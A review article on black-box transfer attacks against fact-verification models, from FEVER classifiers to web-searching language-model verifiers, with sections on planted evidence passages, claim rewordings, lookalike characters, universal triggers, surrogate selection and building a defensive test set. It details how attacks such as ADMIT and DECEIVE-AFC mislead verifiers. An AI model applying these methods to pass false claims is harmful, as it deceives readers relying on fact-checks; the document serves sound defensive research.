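# Defending fact-verification models against black-box transfer attacks

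## What a fact-verification model does and where it can be attacked

A fact-verification model, or verifier, takes a claim and some written evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Interest in verifiers comes from the need to check claims faster than people can. A professional fact-checker may need hours or days for a single claim (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025, *CAMOUFLAGE*), and false claims appear online much faster than that.

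The usual way to mislead a verifier into passing a false claim is with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model errs although the correct verdict has not changed. Even if the operator keeps the verifier's inner workings secret, an attacker can attempt a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on another model and submitting them to the verifier. This can work because some examples that fool one model also fool another.

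### From claim to verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides a full fact-checking system into four stages, which the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" can illustrate. The claim comes from FEVER, the dataset behind most research in this area, and appears with its Wikipedia evidence in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The system first picks out a claim worth checking, and this one qualifies because it is specific and a source can settle it. In the retrieval stage, the system searches a collection such as Wikipedia, finds the page on Telemundo and selects the sentence that describes an American Spanish-language network owned by Comcast. The verifier then compares the claim with that sentence, detects the conflict between "English" and "Spanish", and returns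 "refuted". Some systems finish with a justification, a short text that explains how the evidence leads to the verdict.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, write the same process as a formula:

f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)

Here c is the claim, E(c) is the evidence the system retrieves for it, y is the verdict and j is the justification. The claim appears twice on the left because the verifier receives it directly and its wording also determines which evidence is retrieved. Changing the wording can therefore cause errors at either step.

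### FEVER and the systems now in use

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims, in two rounds. In the first, annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They also wrote altered versions of these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one name or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In the second round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim one of three verdicts.

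- *Supported*: the selected sentences alone give strong reason to believe the claim.
- *Refuted*: the selected sentences alone give stronger reason to believe that the claim is false.
- *Not enough information*: nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim either way.

The third verdict, "not enough information", can be hard to apply. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to choose "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. By the same reasoning, a Spanish-language network might also broadcast in English, yet the Telemundo claim is labelled "refuted". Such borderline cases matter for the study of attacks because an attack succeeds only if the model's verdict is wrong, which can be judged only against a reliable label. FEVER's labels are fairly reliable. When Thorne and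 colleagues re-examined 227 examples, they found only four with a wrong label, though more had insufficient evidence attached.

The first system for FEVER ranked pages and sentences by the words they shared with the claim and passed the highest-ranked sentences to a classifier. It gave the correct verdict for 50.91% of claims. This fell to 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required the correct evidence for "supported" and "refuted" claims. Later systems mostly kept the division into document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020).

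Two kinds of verifier are now in use. The older kind is a fine-tuned classifier. Developers train a general language model of modest size, such as BERT, on labelled claims and evidence, and it checks claims against a fixed collection of documents. The newer kind is a large language model that interprets the claim, writes its own web search queries, summarises the results, and produces a verdict with a justification. It is typically tested on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, with evidence from the open web and a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) notes that systems built on large language models now dominate the leaderboards of fact-verification competitions.

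The two kinds are not sharply divided. The winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition used long-context retrieval over a fixed evidence store, under rules that allowed one minute per claim and banned closed models. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) compares that system with fine-tuned classifiers and with language models that had no task-specific training, so researchers still study the older kind.

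Language models already write fact-checks that the public reads. The social network X lets users and AI programs draft corrective "Community Notes" for posts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's report that eight bots write half of the notes. A note appears on a post only after human raters with differing views agree on it, a check that most research systems lack.

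Research on robustness has not kept pace with this shift. Most of the attacks that Liu and colleagues review were tested on FEVER, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that work on language models as the vulnerable part of a checking system is still comparatively limited, although growing. A robustness gain on a FEVER classifier is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain on a model that searches the web.

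### Three points of attack

Liu and colleagues count 53 published attacks: 38 on the claim, 13 on the evidence and two that consist of newly written claim-evidence pairs. They find published defences against 13 of the 53.

A claim attack rewrites the claim without changing the evidence. "Telemundo is an English-language television network" might become a chatty sentence with the same content, or one that describes the network indirectly instead of naming it. The correct verdict is still "refuted", but the rewording can keep the retriever from finding the Telemundo page, or confuse the model's comparison of the claim with the right page. Liu and colleagues cite a retrieval experiment in which colloquial rewordings of FEVER claims cut the share of correct documents that one retriever found from 90% to 72.2%. The attacker only needs to control the wording of a claim, which anyone who writes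 a post can do.

An evidence attack leaves the claim unchanged and adds, alters or hides documents. An attacker might publish a page that describes Telemundo as an English-language network, change the encyclopaedia's sentence, or reword that sentence so that the search no longer finds it. The first two push the verdict towards "supported", and the third pushes it towards "not enough information". Standard benchmarks do not measure vulnerability to these attacks, because FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC all supply clean and complete evidence, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) observes.

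Researchers disagree about how realistic evidence attacks are. Ou and colleagues consider them often impractical against systems that search the open web, because the attacker would have to control the sources. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, answer that the public can edit many sources. Their attacker can only add passages, not change the genuine ones. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) adds that AVeriTeC's evidence collections draw on 397,491 sources, including user-generated platforms. An attacker can easily publish a false page but must also get a search engine to return it. Wu and colleagues simulated that step by placing their passages directly in the collection, so their experiments show what happens once a false page is there, but not how often an attacker could get it there.

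The third group changes claim and evidence together to expose a dataset shortcut, a pattern in the training data that predicts the verdict without any comparison of the two. Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT model on FEVER claims without the evidence, and it still reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same verdict. Phrases such as "did not" predicted "refuted" because annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. To remove such cues, the researchers wrote a mirror image of each pair. For the Telemundo pair, the new claim is that Telemundo is a Spanish-language network, and the invented evidence sentence describes it as English-language. Combining both claims with both evidence sentences gives four pairs in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that uses only the claim can do no better than chance. An ordinary BERT verifier's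 accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted development pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

An attacker can't submit such a pair to a working system, because the system retrieves its own evidence. The pairs instead help diagnose shortcuts a model has learned, which matter for transfer because two models trained on FEVER can learn the same one.

Training a model to rely on the evidence it is given does not protect against planted evidence and may make the model more vulnerable to it. In the test of Schuster and colleagues, a good verifier follows the invented sentence that calls Telemundo an English-language network and returns "supported" for the original claim. If an attacker plants the same sentence on the web, following it is a mistake. The two cases differ only in where the evidence comes from, so something else in the system has to judge whether the source deserves trust.

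### Transfer attacks and query attacks

The target model is the model the attacker wants to mislead. With white-box access, the attacker knows its architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways to exploit black-box access. In a score-based attack, the target returns its confidence along with the verdict. If rewording the Telemundo claim lowers the confidence in "refuted", the attacker knows that the change helped and builds on it. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only the verdict, so a failed attempt gives much less guidance. Both are query attacks, in which the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the input step by step.

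In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the target's answers to develop an adversarial example. The attacker works on a surrogate model, a substitute that can be run freely, and sends only the finished example to the target. NIST also describes a mixed form, in which the attacker first queries the target and trains the surrogate on its replies. Query limits hinder this mixed form, as they do query attacks, but they don't hinder an attacker who uses a ready-made surrogate.

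Studies that use the term "black-box" differ widely in what they let the attacker see. In Liu and colleagues' survey tables, it means only that the attacker does not know the model's architecture. Bethany and colleagues complain that two earlier attacks, XARELLO and TREPAT, are described as black-box yet need the target's probabilities. Their own attack needs only true-or-false answers and about ten queries, which is a stricter setting, but it still relies on querying the target. In *Fact2Fiction*, the attacker first asks the target for its verdict and justification on each claim, then writes false evidence in response.

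In Wu and colleagues' study, the attacker has no contact with the target while creating the attack. A language model rewrites a false passage until a proxy verifier, GPT-4o, returns the desired verdict. The researchers then tested the finished passages on ten other models. Ou and colleagues likewise refine their claims on a surrogate that searches the web, then test them on three other systems.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the target reveals during crafting | Type |
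|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | Claim | True or false, about ten times | Query |
| *Fact2Fiction* | Evidence | A verdict and justification for each claim | Query |
| Wu and colleagues | Evidence | Nothing | Transfer |
| Ou and colleagues | Claim | Nothing | Transfer |

All four studies describe their setting as black-box. Bethany and colleagues and Wu and colleagues even use similar procedures, in which a language model keeps rewriting until a verdict flips, but they differ in which model gives that verdict. Bethany and colleagues report an average success rate of 46.92% across four systems, which measures how well an attack works when the attacker can get ten answers from the target. It does not measure how many examples made against another model would also fool the target, and the two rates can differ widely. In the study by Ou and colleagues, the attack succeeded with 36.6%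 of adversarial claims on the surrogate and with 18.8% to 31.4% on the three targets.

An operator can make query attacks slower and more expensive by hiding the model, charging for each call and blocking users who send too many requests. These measures don't hinder the attacker's work on a surrogate, where all the failed attempts take place. The operator receives only a single claim that looks like any other. In an evidence attack, the attacker need not contact the operator at all, because the system's own search retrieves the false page from the web. Suitable surrogates are also easy to obtain, since FEVER, BERT and many larger models are public and other models can be rented. Secrecy does prevent the attacker from knowing which examples will work, but that may not matter to someone who can post a hundred claims.

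The defender therefore starts by measuring how many transferred examples mislead the verifier being defended, since most published black-box figures measure something else. The next step is to train the model to be harder to mislead. Training cannot supply a sentence that the search missed or reveal that a fluent page is forged, so the defender then adds filters on the claim and the evidence. Finally, the defender attacks the finished system again with full knowledge of its defences. NIST recommends this because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and one team got around 13 of them with attacks designed to defeat them.

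## How attacks crafted on one model mislead another

An attacker who cannot use the target's answers has to look for its mistakes in another model. Write s for the surrogate, c for the original claim and y* for the correct verdict. In a claim attack, the attacker searches for a new wording c′ that

maximises Loss(s(c′, E(c′)), y*)

subject to the condition that y* is still the correct verdict on c′.

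The loss measures how far the surrogate's output is from the correct verdict, and E(c′) is the evidence the surrogate retrieves for the new wording. The attacker then submits c′ to the target, and the attack succeeds if the target returns anything other than y*.

The attacker's edit must not change the correct verdict. Otherwise, the attacker could change "Telemundo is an English-language television network" to say "Spanish-language", and the verdict would correctly flip from "refuted" to "supported". No program can compute the correct verdict for certain, so researchers use a measurable substitute. Ou and colleagues limit how much the altered claim c′ can differ in meaning from the original claim c. They also require the system's written justification to stay relevant to the claim, because an irrelevant one would alert a human reader.

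In an evidence attack, the attacker instead writes a small set of passages P that makes the surrogate return the wrong verdict when given P alongside genuine evidence. The attack transfers only if the target's own retriever selects these passages and they also mislead the target's verifier.

### Why an error carries over

If the attacker changes an input by a small amount δ, the target's loss changes by roughly

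δ · ∇L(target)

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker chose δ to follow the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss therefore rises if the two gradients point in similar directions, and barely moves if they are at right angles. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a study of image models, measure this similarity as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, following earlier work that linked it to transfer. Words cannot change by small amounts, so for text the calculation is only a guide.

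Two separately built verifiers may have similar gradients, or make similar errors, because they share training data, pretrained models and the sources they search. The evidence for each explanation is uneven.

**Training data.** Two verifiers trained on FEVER could both learn the shortcut that links "did not" to "refuted", and an attack that exploits it in one should then work on the other. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, show how easily an attacker can find such a shortcut. They looked for universal triggers, single words that push the verdict towards a chosen class when placed in front of many different claims. Starting with the word "a" as a placeholder, they searched the model's vocabulary for the word w that minimises

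(e(w) − e(a)) · ∇L

Here e(w) and e(a) are embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. L is the loss for the verdict the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to lower it. Averaging the gradient over many claims makes the trigger universal.

Their verifier, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on FEVER, scored an F1 of 0.938 on supported claims. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ten best triggers for changing the verdict to "refuted" cut the score to 0.060 on average, and the word "nothing" alone cut it to 0.014. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers across all pairs of verdicts were negation words.

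Much of this damage is not real, because putting "nothing" in front of a true claim can make it false, and "refuted" is then the right answer. When Atanasova and colleagues added a second objective that kept the meaning close to the original, the average F1 fell only to 0.702, and one negation word remained among the 18. They also had GPT-2 write complete claims around the triggers from this second search. The verifier scored 0.635 on 156 such claims, compared with 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims.

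The triggers work across claims, but they were tested only on the model that supplied the gradients, so the results don't show whether they also work on other models. If they do, an attacker could find a phrase once, using a verifier they trained themselves, and attach it to any number of claims.

**Pretrained models and tokenisers.** Better evidence on this comes from an older study, *Fact-Saboteurs*, in which Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) altered up to five Wikipedia sentences per claim so that a FEVER verifier could no longer use them. One version of the attack replaces letters with lookalike characters, chosen to mislead a BERT classifier used as the surrogate. People see no difference, but the model's tokeniser, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, no longer recognises the words. Another version paraphrases the sentence in fluent English and leaves out the detail that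 matters. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both on four verifiers, two built on BERT and two on a larger RoBERTa, which has a different vocabulary.

| Verifier | Accuracy on supported claims, no attack | Lookalike characters | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT with BERT | 89.0% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| CorefBERT | 87.5% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| KGAT with RoBERTa | 91.5% | 60.6% | 56.8% |
| CorefRoBERTa | 92.2% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

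Lookalike characters lowered the BERT verifiers' scores by 48 to 49 percentage points and the RoBERTa verifiers' by 27 to 31. The paraphrase lowered all four verifiers' scores by 35 to 38 points. Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute the character attack's weaker transfer to the RoBERTa models to their different vocabulary. These models are also larger and had different pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokeniser. But if they were more robust in general, the paraphrase should also have affected them much less than the BERT models, and it affected them only slightly less.

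In the same study, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the attacker's surrogate models on only 10% of FEVER, and the results changed by at most about 3.5 points. An attacker evidently needs very little of the defender's data. It remains unclear what happens when the attacker has none of it, since the 10% still came from FEVER.

Systems that search the web may fail together even if their language models have little in common. If a rewording pushes the decisive page out of the search results, every system that sends a similar query to a similar search engine loses that page. Ou and colleagues designed several of their rewordings to do this, using rare synonyms, descriptions in place of names, and background detail that dilutes the keywords. They also note that their surrogate does well on unaltered claims partly because it often finds a published fact-check of the same claim. Hiding that article would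 hurt any system that relied on it. This explanation is plausible but is still conjecture, because the study did not change the search engine while keeping the verifier fixed.

### Claim attacks on systems that search the web

Ou and colleagues' attack, DECEIVE-AFC, provides the most direct measurement of how well adversarial claims transfer between current kinds of system. They used 1,642 claims, split almost evenly between true and false, from the test set of the fact-checking benchmark MOCHEG, after dropping those without a definite verdict.

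The surrogate was GPT-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web before answering. Another copy of GPT-4o reworded each claim, and the surrogate judged the result. If the verdict didn't change, a planning component chose whether to refine the same approach or try another, for at most ten rounds. Some rewordings targeted the model's search, and others targeted its reasoning. Some of those aimed at reasoning used double negatives, so the Telemundo claim might become "It is not untrue that Telemundo is an English-language television network". Others replaced a direct statement with a chain of descriptions, so the system had to work out who or what the claim was about before checking it. Automatic tests rejected rewordings that changed the meaning, and people reviewed borderline cases.

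The finished claims were then given to three systems that had not been used in the rewriting. HiSS splits a claim into smaller claims and checks each through a series of questions. LEMMA generates several search queries and adds the results to a language model's reasoning. DEFAME selects which search tools to use and how far to search at each step.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Success relative to surrogate |
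|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (surrogate) | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | 1 |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 0.53 |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 0.51 |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 0.86 |

After the attack, LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy on an evenly divided set of claims. Ou and colleagues also tried simple spelling attacks on the same three systems, such as swapped letters and lookalike characters. These succeeded on 4.3% to 12.1% of claims.

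It is less clear how much of the success came from the surrogate. A double negation may confuse any verifier, whether or not the attacker first tried it on a surrogate. Separating the two effects would require testing the targets on similar rewordings written without the surrogate's feedback, and the researchers report no such comparison.

The last column gives the ratio of two overall success rates, not a transfer rate. A transfer rate is the share of claims fooling the surrogate that also fool the target, counting only claims whose original wording both systems judged correctly. The ratio 0.53 doesn't show whether the same claims fooled both systems.

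In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims that both systems classify correctly before the attack, the rewritten versions fool the surrogate on 366 claims and HiSS on 195. The ratio of the averages is 0.53 regardless of how many claims fool both systems, but the transfer rate depends on that overlap. It is 53% if all 195 claims that fool HiSS also fool the surrogate, 27% if only 100 do, and zero if none do.

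The ratio gives an upper limit in this idealised example but not with the real figures, because the systems started from different accuracies and therefore got different claims right. The denominators are also uncertain. Ou and colleagues define success as a share of the adversarial claims, but the surrogate's 36.6% is exactly its loss of accuracy divided by its starting accuracy (33.1 / 90.5), as if only claims it had first judged correctly counted. The same calculation gives 20.1% for HiSS, 22.7% for LEMMA and 31.8% for DEFAME, which is close to the published values for HiSS and DEFAME but not for LEMMA. Defenders can conclude from the study that claims written against one web-searching system seriously reduce the accuracy of others, but only a claim-by-claim record could show how likely a particular successful claim is to work again.

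### Evidence attacks across retrievers and verifiers

Abdelnabi and Fritz found that keeping the target's retriever secret hardly protected the system. They compared an attacker who had the target's own BERT retriever with one who had trained the same architecture from a different random start, and with one who used ESIM, an older and weaker kind of network. In attacks using lookalike characters, the target's accuracy on supported claims fell to 39.6%, 40.6% and 43.1% respectively. On refuted claims, accuracy was between 49.9% and 50.9% for all three attackers.

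Their attacker never had the target's verifier, so they did not make the equivalent comparison for it. The surrogate judged one sentence at a time, while the target combined five sentences in a graph network. They did compare an attacker that had a surrogate verifier with one that had only a retriever. Five character changes chosen with the retriever alone left accuracy on supported claims at 62.3%, compared with 39.6% when the attacker had a surrogate verifier. Twelve changes chosen with the retriever alone lowered accuracy to 25.9%, so an attacker without a verifier can evidently compensate by altering more of the text.

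All of these attacks overwrite genuine evidence. When the altered sentences appeared alongside the originals instead, accuracy on supported claims stayed at 88.3%, almost the same as without an attack. Planted evidence, however, can mislead a model without replacing anything. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a model to rewrite refuting sentences so that they supported the false claim. Adding two such sentences per claim to the collection reduced accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 51.2%.

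In the next step, the attacker generated 60 rewrites and kept those that the surrogate verifier scored as most supportive. The target's accuracy fell another 12.8 points, to 38.4%. Its retriever found the planted sentences about equally often in both versions of the attack, so the extra drop came from their effect on the verdict. Text that misled the surrogate was therefore more likely to mislead the target, even though the two verifiers were built differently.

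The attacks also had broadly similar results when the claims were paraphrased after the evidence was in place. An attacker therefore does not have to predict the exact wording that someone will later check.

These experiments used FEVER classifiers from around 2020. Wu and colleagues extended the idea to large language models with ADMIT, which uses GPT-4o as the surrogate. They took 100 claims from each of four datasets covering general knowledge, science, climate and health, all of which GPT-4o judged correctly when given genuine evidence. An attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict, so an answer of "not enough information" counted as a failure.

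For each passage, the attacker searched the web for genuine evidence against the verdict it wanted. A language model then wrote the passage, in at most 50 words, and GPT-4o, the surrogate, judged the claim from both the passage and the genuine evidence. The language model had up to 50 attempts, and its only feedback was whether the verdict had flipped. Depending on the dataset, 19% to 44% of passages took all 50 attempts. The attack kept the last attempt for these, so the success rates below include passages that may never have flipped the surrogate's verdict.

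The attack planted five passages per claim. When the verifier read five passages, the attack succeeded on 84% of claims against GPT-4o, the model it was crafted on, and on an average of 87% against the ten other language models. When the verifier read ten passages, at least half of them genuine, the rates were 68% and about 76%. Wu and colleagues report overall averages of 86% and 75%, but these include GPT-4o and so are not purely transfer results.

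The attack thus worked better, on average, on models it had never been tried on. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, gave the wrong verdict on 87% of claims in the ten-passage setting, or 1.28 times the figure for GPT-4o. This is a ratio of averages, not a transfer rate, which cannot exceed 1. The choice of claims may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o had judged all of them correctly beforehand, but the researchers did not check this for the other models, so some of the attack's apparent successes may be errors those models would have made anyway. Results also varied among the targets. The reasoning model o1-mini gave the attacker's verdict on 62.5% of claims in the same setting.

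The choice of surrogate mattered less than one might expect. On FEVER, Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B as both writer and surrogate. The attack's success rate rose from 81% to 86% against GPT-3.5-turbo and fell from 74% to 63% against LLaMA3.3-70B. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-14B produced passages that misled GPT-4o on 52% of claims. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack entirely on freely available models.

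Feedback from a surrogate model seems to matter. When the researchers removed both the genuine evidence and the surrogate from the writing process, attack success against o1-mini fell by about 32 points, although the retriever still found nearly all the passages. Because they removed both at once, the result doesn't show which removal contributed more to the drop.

One of their examples suggests that the writer learns from the feedback to make misleading arguments that accommodate the genuine evidence. The false claim was that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. GPT-4o rejected flat denials and invented legal arguments, but it accepted a passage that conceded Amsterdam's constitutional title and described The Hague, where the government sits, as the de facto capital. That argument doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, so another model, or a person, might accept it for the same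 reason. This may be why such attacks transfer so well between language models, whereas attacks that use lookalike characters are less effective on models with different vocabularies. Persuasive passages don't always transfer, however. A passage about a leaked report of stable sea levels around Tuvalu convinced LLaMA3.3-70B, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the genuine evidence.

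The passages must also be retrieved before they can mislead the verifier. Wu and colleagues started each passage with a list of search questions about the claim, written without consulting any retriever. Across four retrievers, from the word-matching method BM25 to neural models, the questions raised the average share of planted passages that appeared in the top five results from 77% to 92%. The lowest share with the questions was 81%, for the neural retriever Contriever. In the FEVER collection, the five planted passages competed with 5.4 million genuine ones. Retrievers rank text by how closely it resembles the query, so a passage written to resemble likely queries works on all of them.

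Letting the verifier plan its own searches did not help. A GPT-4o agent that wrote its own queries and searched repeatedly gave the attacker's verdict on 88% to 94% of claims, depending on the dataset. The agent used the same language model as the surrogate, so this result shows that the attack transfers to a different procedure, but not that it transfers to a different model.

### Which surrogate transfers best

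A defender testing a verifier has to choose which surrogate models to craft attacks on. The most detailed research on this choice concerns images, and its findings conflict on defended surrogates, which are models trained or equipped to resist attacks.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, also makes the model a better surrogate for crafting attacks. They crafted attacks on four small architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on eight larger architectures in both versions. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models and found instead that attackers do best when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended.

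Both studies used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For the first study, the table gives the target's accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For the second, it gives the accuracy lost, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues: accuracy left | Fenaux and colleagues: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 13.2% | 4.2 points |
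| Undefended surrogate, defended target | 48.1% | 1.7 points |
| Defended surrogate, undefended target | 26.6% | 8.2 points |
| Undefended surrogate, undefended target | 32.9% | 33.2 points |

The studies agree that defended targets are more vulnerable to attacks crafted on defended surrogates than to attacks crafted on undefended ones. For undefended targets, Awad and colleagues find that defended surrogates work somewhat better, but Fenaux and colleagues find that they work about four times worse.

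The size of the permitted change may explain part of this. Awad and colleagues let each pixel value move by up to 16 steps out of 255, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed four. Wang and colleagues warn that a 16-step change can spoil an image for almost any model, so an attack can appear to transfer even when the models share no weakness. In their tests at 16 steps, a basic attack crafted on one robustly trained classifier misled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time. At four steps, the same basic attack from a robust ResNet-50 misled a standard ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images. The two results come from different surrogates, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The second result shows that sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer.

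Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates produce better attacks. Across ten defended models ranging from weak to strong, they found no consistent relationship. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and with ten models, values of that size could reflect either no effect or a moderate one. Attacks on a defended target still benefit from a defended surrogate, but the quality of the surrogate's defence may matter little.

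Wang and colleagues offer a reason why attacks might transfer between defended models. Training for robustness makes models ignore many small details and rely on similar parts of the image, so their remaining weaknesses tend to coincide. How much this matters depends on the defence. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the basic attack transferred on only 5.8% of images at four steps. Among purifiers, which clean an image before the classifier reads it, a version adapted to purifiers transferred on 80.4%. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which favours the attacker. Even so, an operator who installs a well-known purifier may gain less than expected from keeping the choice secret.

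None of this evidence concerns text. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, compared language models, but on sentiment classification and at a very small scale. They made 12 variants of one negative passage by swapping single words for synonyms. Eleven misled BERT, four misled Funnel, one misled RoBERTa and none misled DistilBERT. DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT with the same vocabulary, so it should have been among the easiest targets if shared ancestry were enough for transfer, but 12 variants of one passage are too few to settle the question.

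The experiments above provide the closest evidence for fact verification. The surrogate's vocabulary seems to matter when the attack tampers with characters, and changing the surrogate has a modest effect when the attack relies on a persuasive passage. Neither Abdelnabi and Fritz nor Wu and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, so it is unknown whether an adversarially trained verifier is especially exposed to attacks crafted on another one, as the image studies would predict. A defender who plans to use adversarial training can check by including such a model among the surrogates. Testing with only ordinary models could make the defence look stronger than it is.

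## Building a test set of transferred attacks

A defender can measure transfer with a fixed set of adversarial examples crafted on other models. Building and using one takes six steps:

1. Choose several surrogates that differ from the target and from each other.
2. Choose attacks on characters, words, whole sentences and evidence.
3. Craft the examples on the surrogates, without consulting the target.
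4. Discard every example whose correct verdict has changed.
5. Freeze the set, along with the original claims and the evidence.
6. Run the target once, on the originals and on the altered versions.

A mistake at any step can make the verifier look stronger or weaker than it is. Step 4 causes the most trouble because many published attacks flip the verdict by changing the claim's meaning.

### Surrogates that differ from the target

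An attacker who knows nothing about the target will probably develop attacks on a different model, called a surrogate, so the test attacks should be built that way too. Some differences between surrogate and target affect transfer much more than others. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews. For each target, they trained a second copy from a different random start and measured how often attacks on one copy misled the other. They then changed one property of the surrogate at a time and measured how far transfer fell below that baseline.

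When synonym-swapping attacks were tested on news classifiers, a different tokeniser between surrogate and target reduced transfer by 28.6 percentage points, a different architecture by 19.7, different word embeddings by 8.5 and a different model size by 6.6. A second attack showed much smaller drops, between 1.3 and 3.0 points, with the four differences ranked in the same order. The surrogates should therefore cover several tokenisers, while larger and smaller versions of one model add little.

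Transfer also depends on which model the examples were crafted on. Examples crafted on LSTMs, an older kind of network, misled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, compared with 39.6% for examples crafted within that family. A defender who used only LSTMs as surrogates could therefore underestimate by about half how often attacks crafted on BERT-family models would mislead a BERT verifier.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends three sources of attacks: the undefended version of the target, a strong adversarially trained model, and an ensemble of surrogates that the attack must fool together. The undefended version probably shares many weaknesses with the defended one, so it gives a demanding test. But using it as a surrogate makes a before-and-after comparison unfair, since the defended version may score better simply because nobody attacked it. *Adversarially Constructed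 Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that examples collected to defeat one model hurt that model disproportionately. The defender can report results separately for examples crafted on the undefended version.

An ensemble of surrogate models helps to avoid attacks that exploit a quirk of one model. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, examples crafted on a small ensemble transferred better than those from a single model, but the gains shrank beyond six members.

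### Attacks of several kinds

A weak attack can make any verifier look robust. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked three of five text classifiers, each time using an ensemble of the other four. Against the same BERT news-topic classifier, two earlier transfer attacks succeeded on 12.7% and 22.4% of texts, while their new attack succeeded on 58.8%.

The counting rule can also raise these success rates, because the attacker submits up to ten versions of each text and the attack succeeds if any one of them misleads the target. If 58.8% of texts have at least one successful version among ten, the share of all versions that succeed could be anywhere from 5.9%, if no text has more than one, to 58.8%, if all ten succeed whenever one does. Ten tries may be realistic for an attacker who can post the same claim repeatedly, but the result is not comparable with that of a test that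 allows only one.

No single kind of attack is enough, because each has its own blind spot.

- **Characters.** Swapped letters and lookalike characters rarely change what a person reads, so nearly all such examples are valid. Their effect depends heavily on the tokeniser, however, and extreme versions become unreadable. When Ou and colleagues replaced letters with digits and symbols, the HiSS system returned so many refusals that they left the result out. The defender should decide beforehand how to count a refusal, which is not a wrong verdict but does leave a false claim unchecked.
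- **Words.** Programs can generate synonym swaps cheaply and in large numbers. But a claim such as "Telemundo is an English-language television network" has few words to spare, and a loose synonym can turn it into another claim.
- **Whole sentences.** Rewriting by a language model is the closest match to what an attacker would now do. It also gives the model the most room to change the claim unnoticed.
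- **Evidence.** Planted passages test a part of the system that claim attacks leave alone. Here too the choice of attack matters. With five planted passages among the ten that the verifier read, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded 13.8 points more often on average than PoisonedRAG, the strongest of four rivals, even though PoisonedRAG had the same number of attempts.

Evidence attacks raise a different validity problem, because they can change the correct verdict even though the claim's truth stays the same. If the attacker erases the only sentence that refutes the claim, "not enough information" may be the right verdict on the remaining evidence. The simplest solution is to leave the genuine evidence in the collection. If the attack has to remove it, the defender must decide the correct verdict before running the target model.

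### Crafting, freezing and running

The defender should not look at the target's answers until the set is final. Otherwise they may drop attacks that failed or revise those that almost worked, which would turn the test into a query attack.

It is worth adding a control group of claims rewritten by the same language model with the same instructions, but without feedback from a surrogate. If the target fails as often on these controls as on the transferred attacks, the failures come from the style of the rewrites, and the surrogate's feedback did not make the attacks more effective. Ou and colleagues' main experiment had no such control group.

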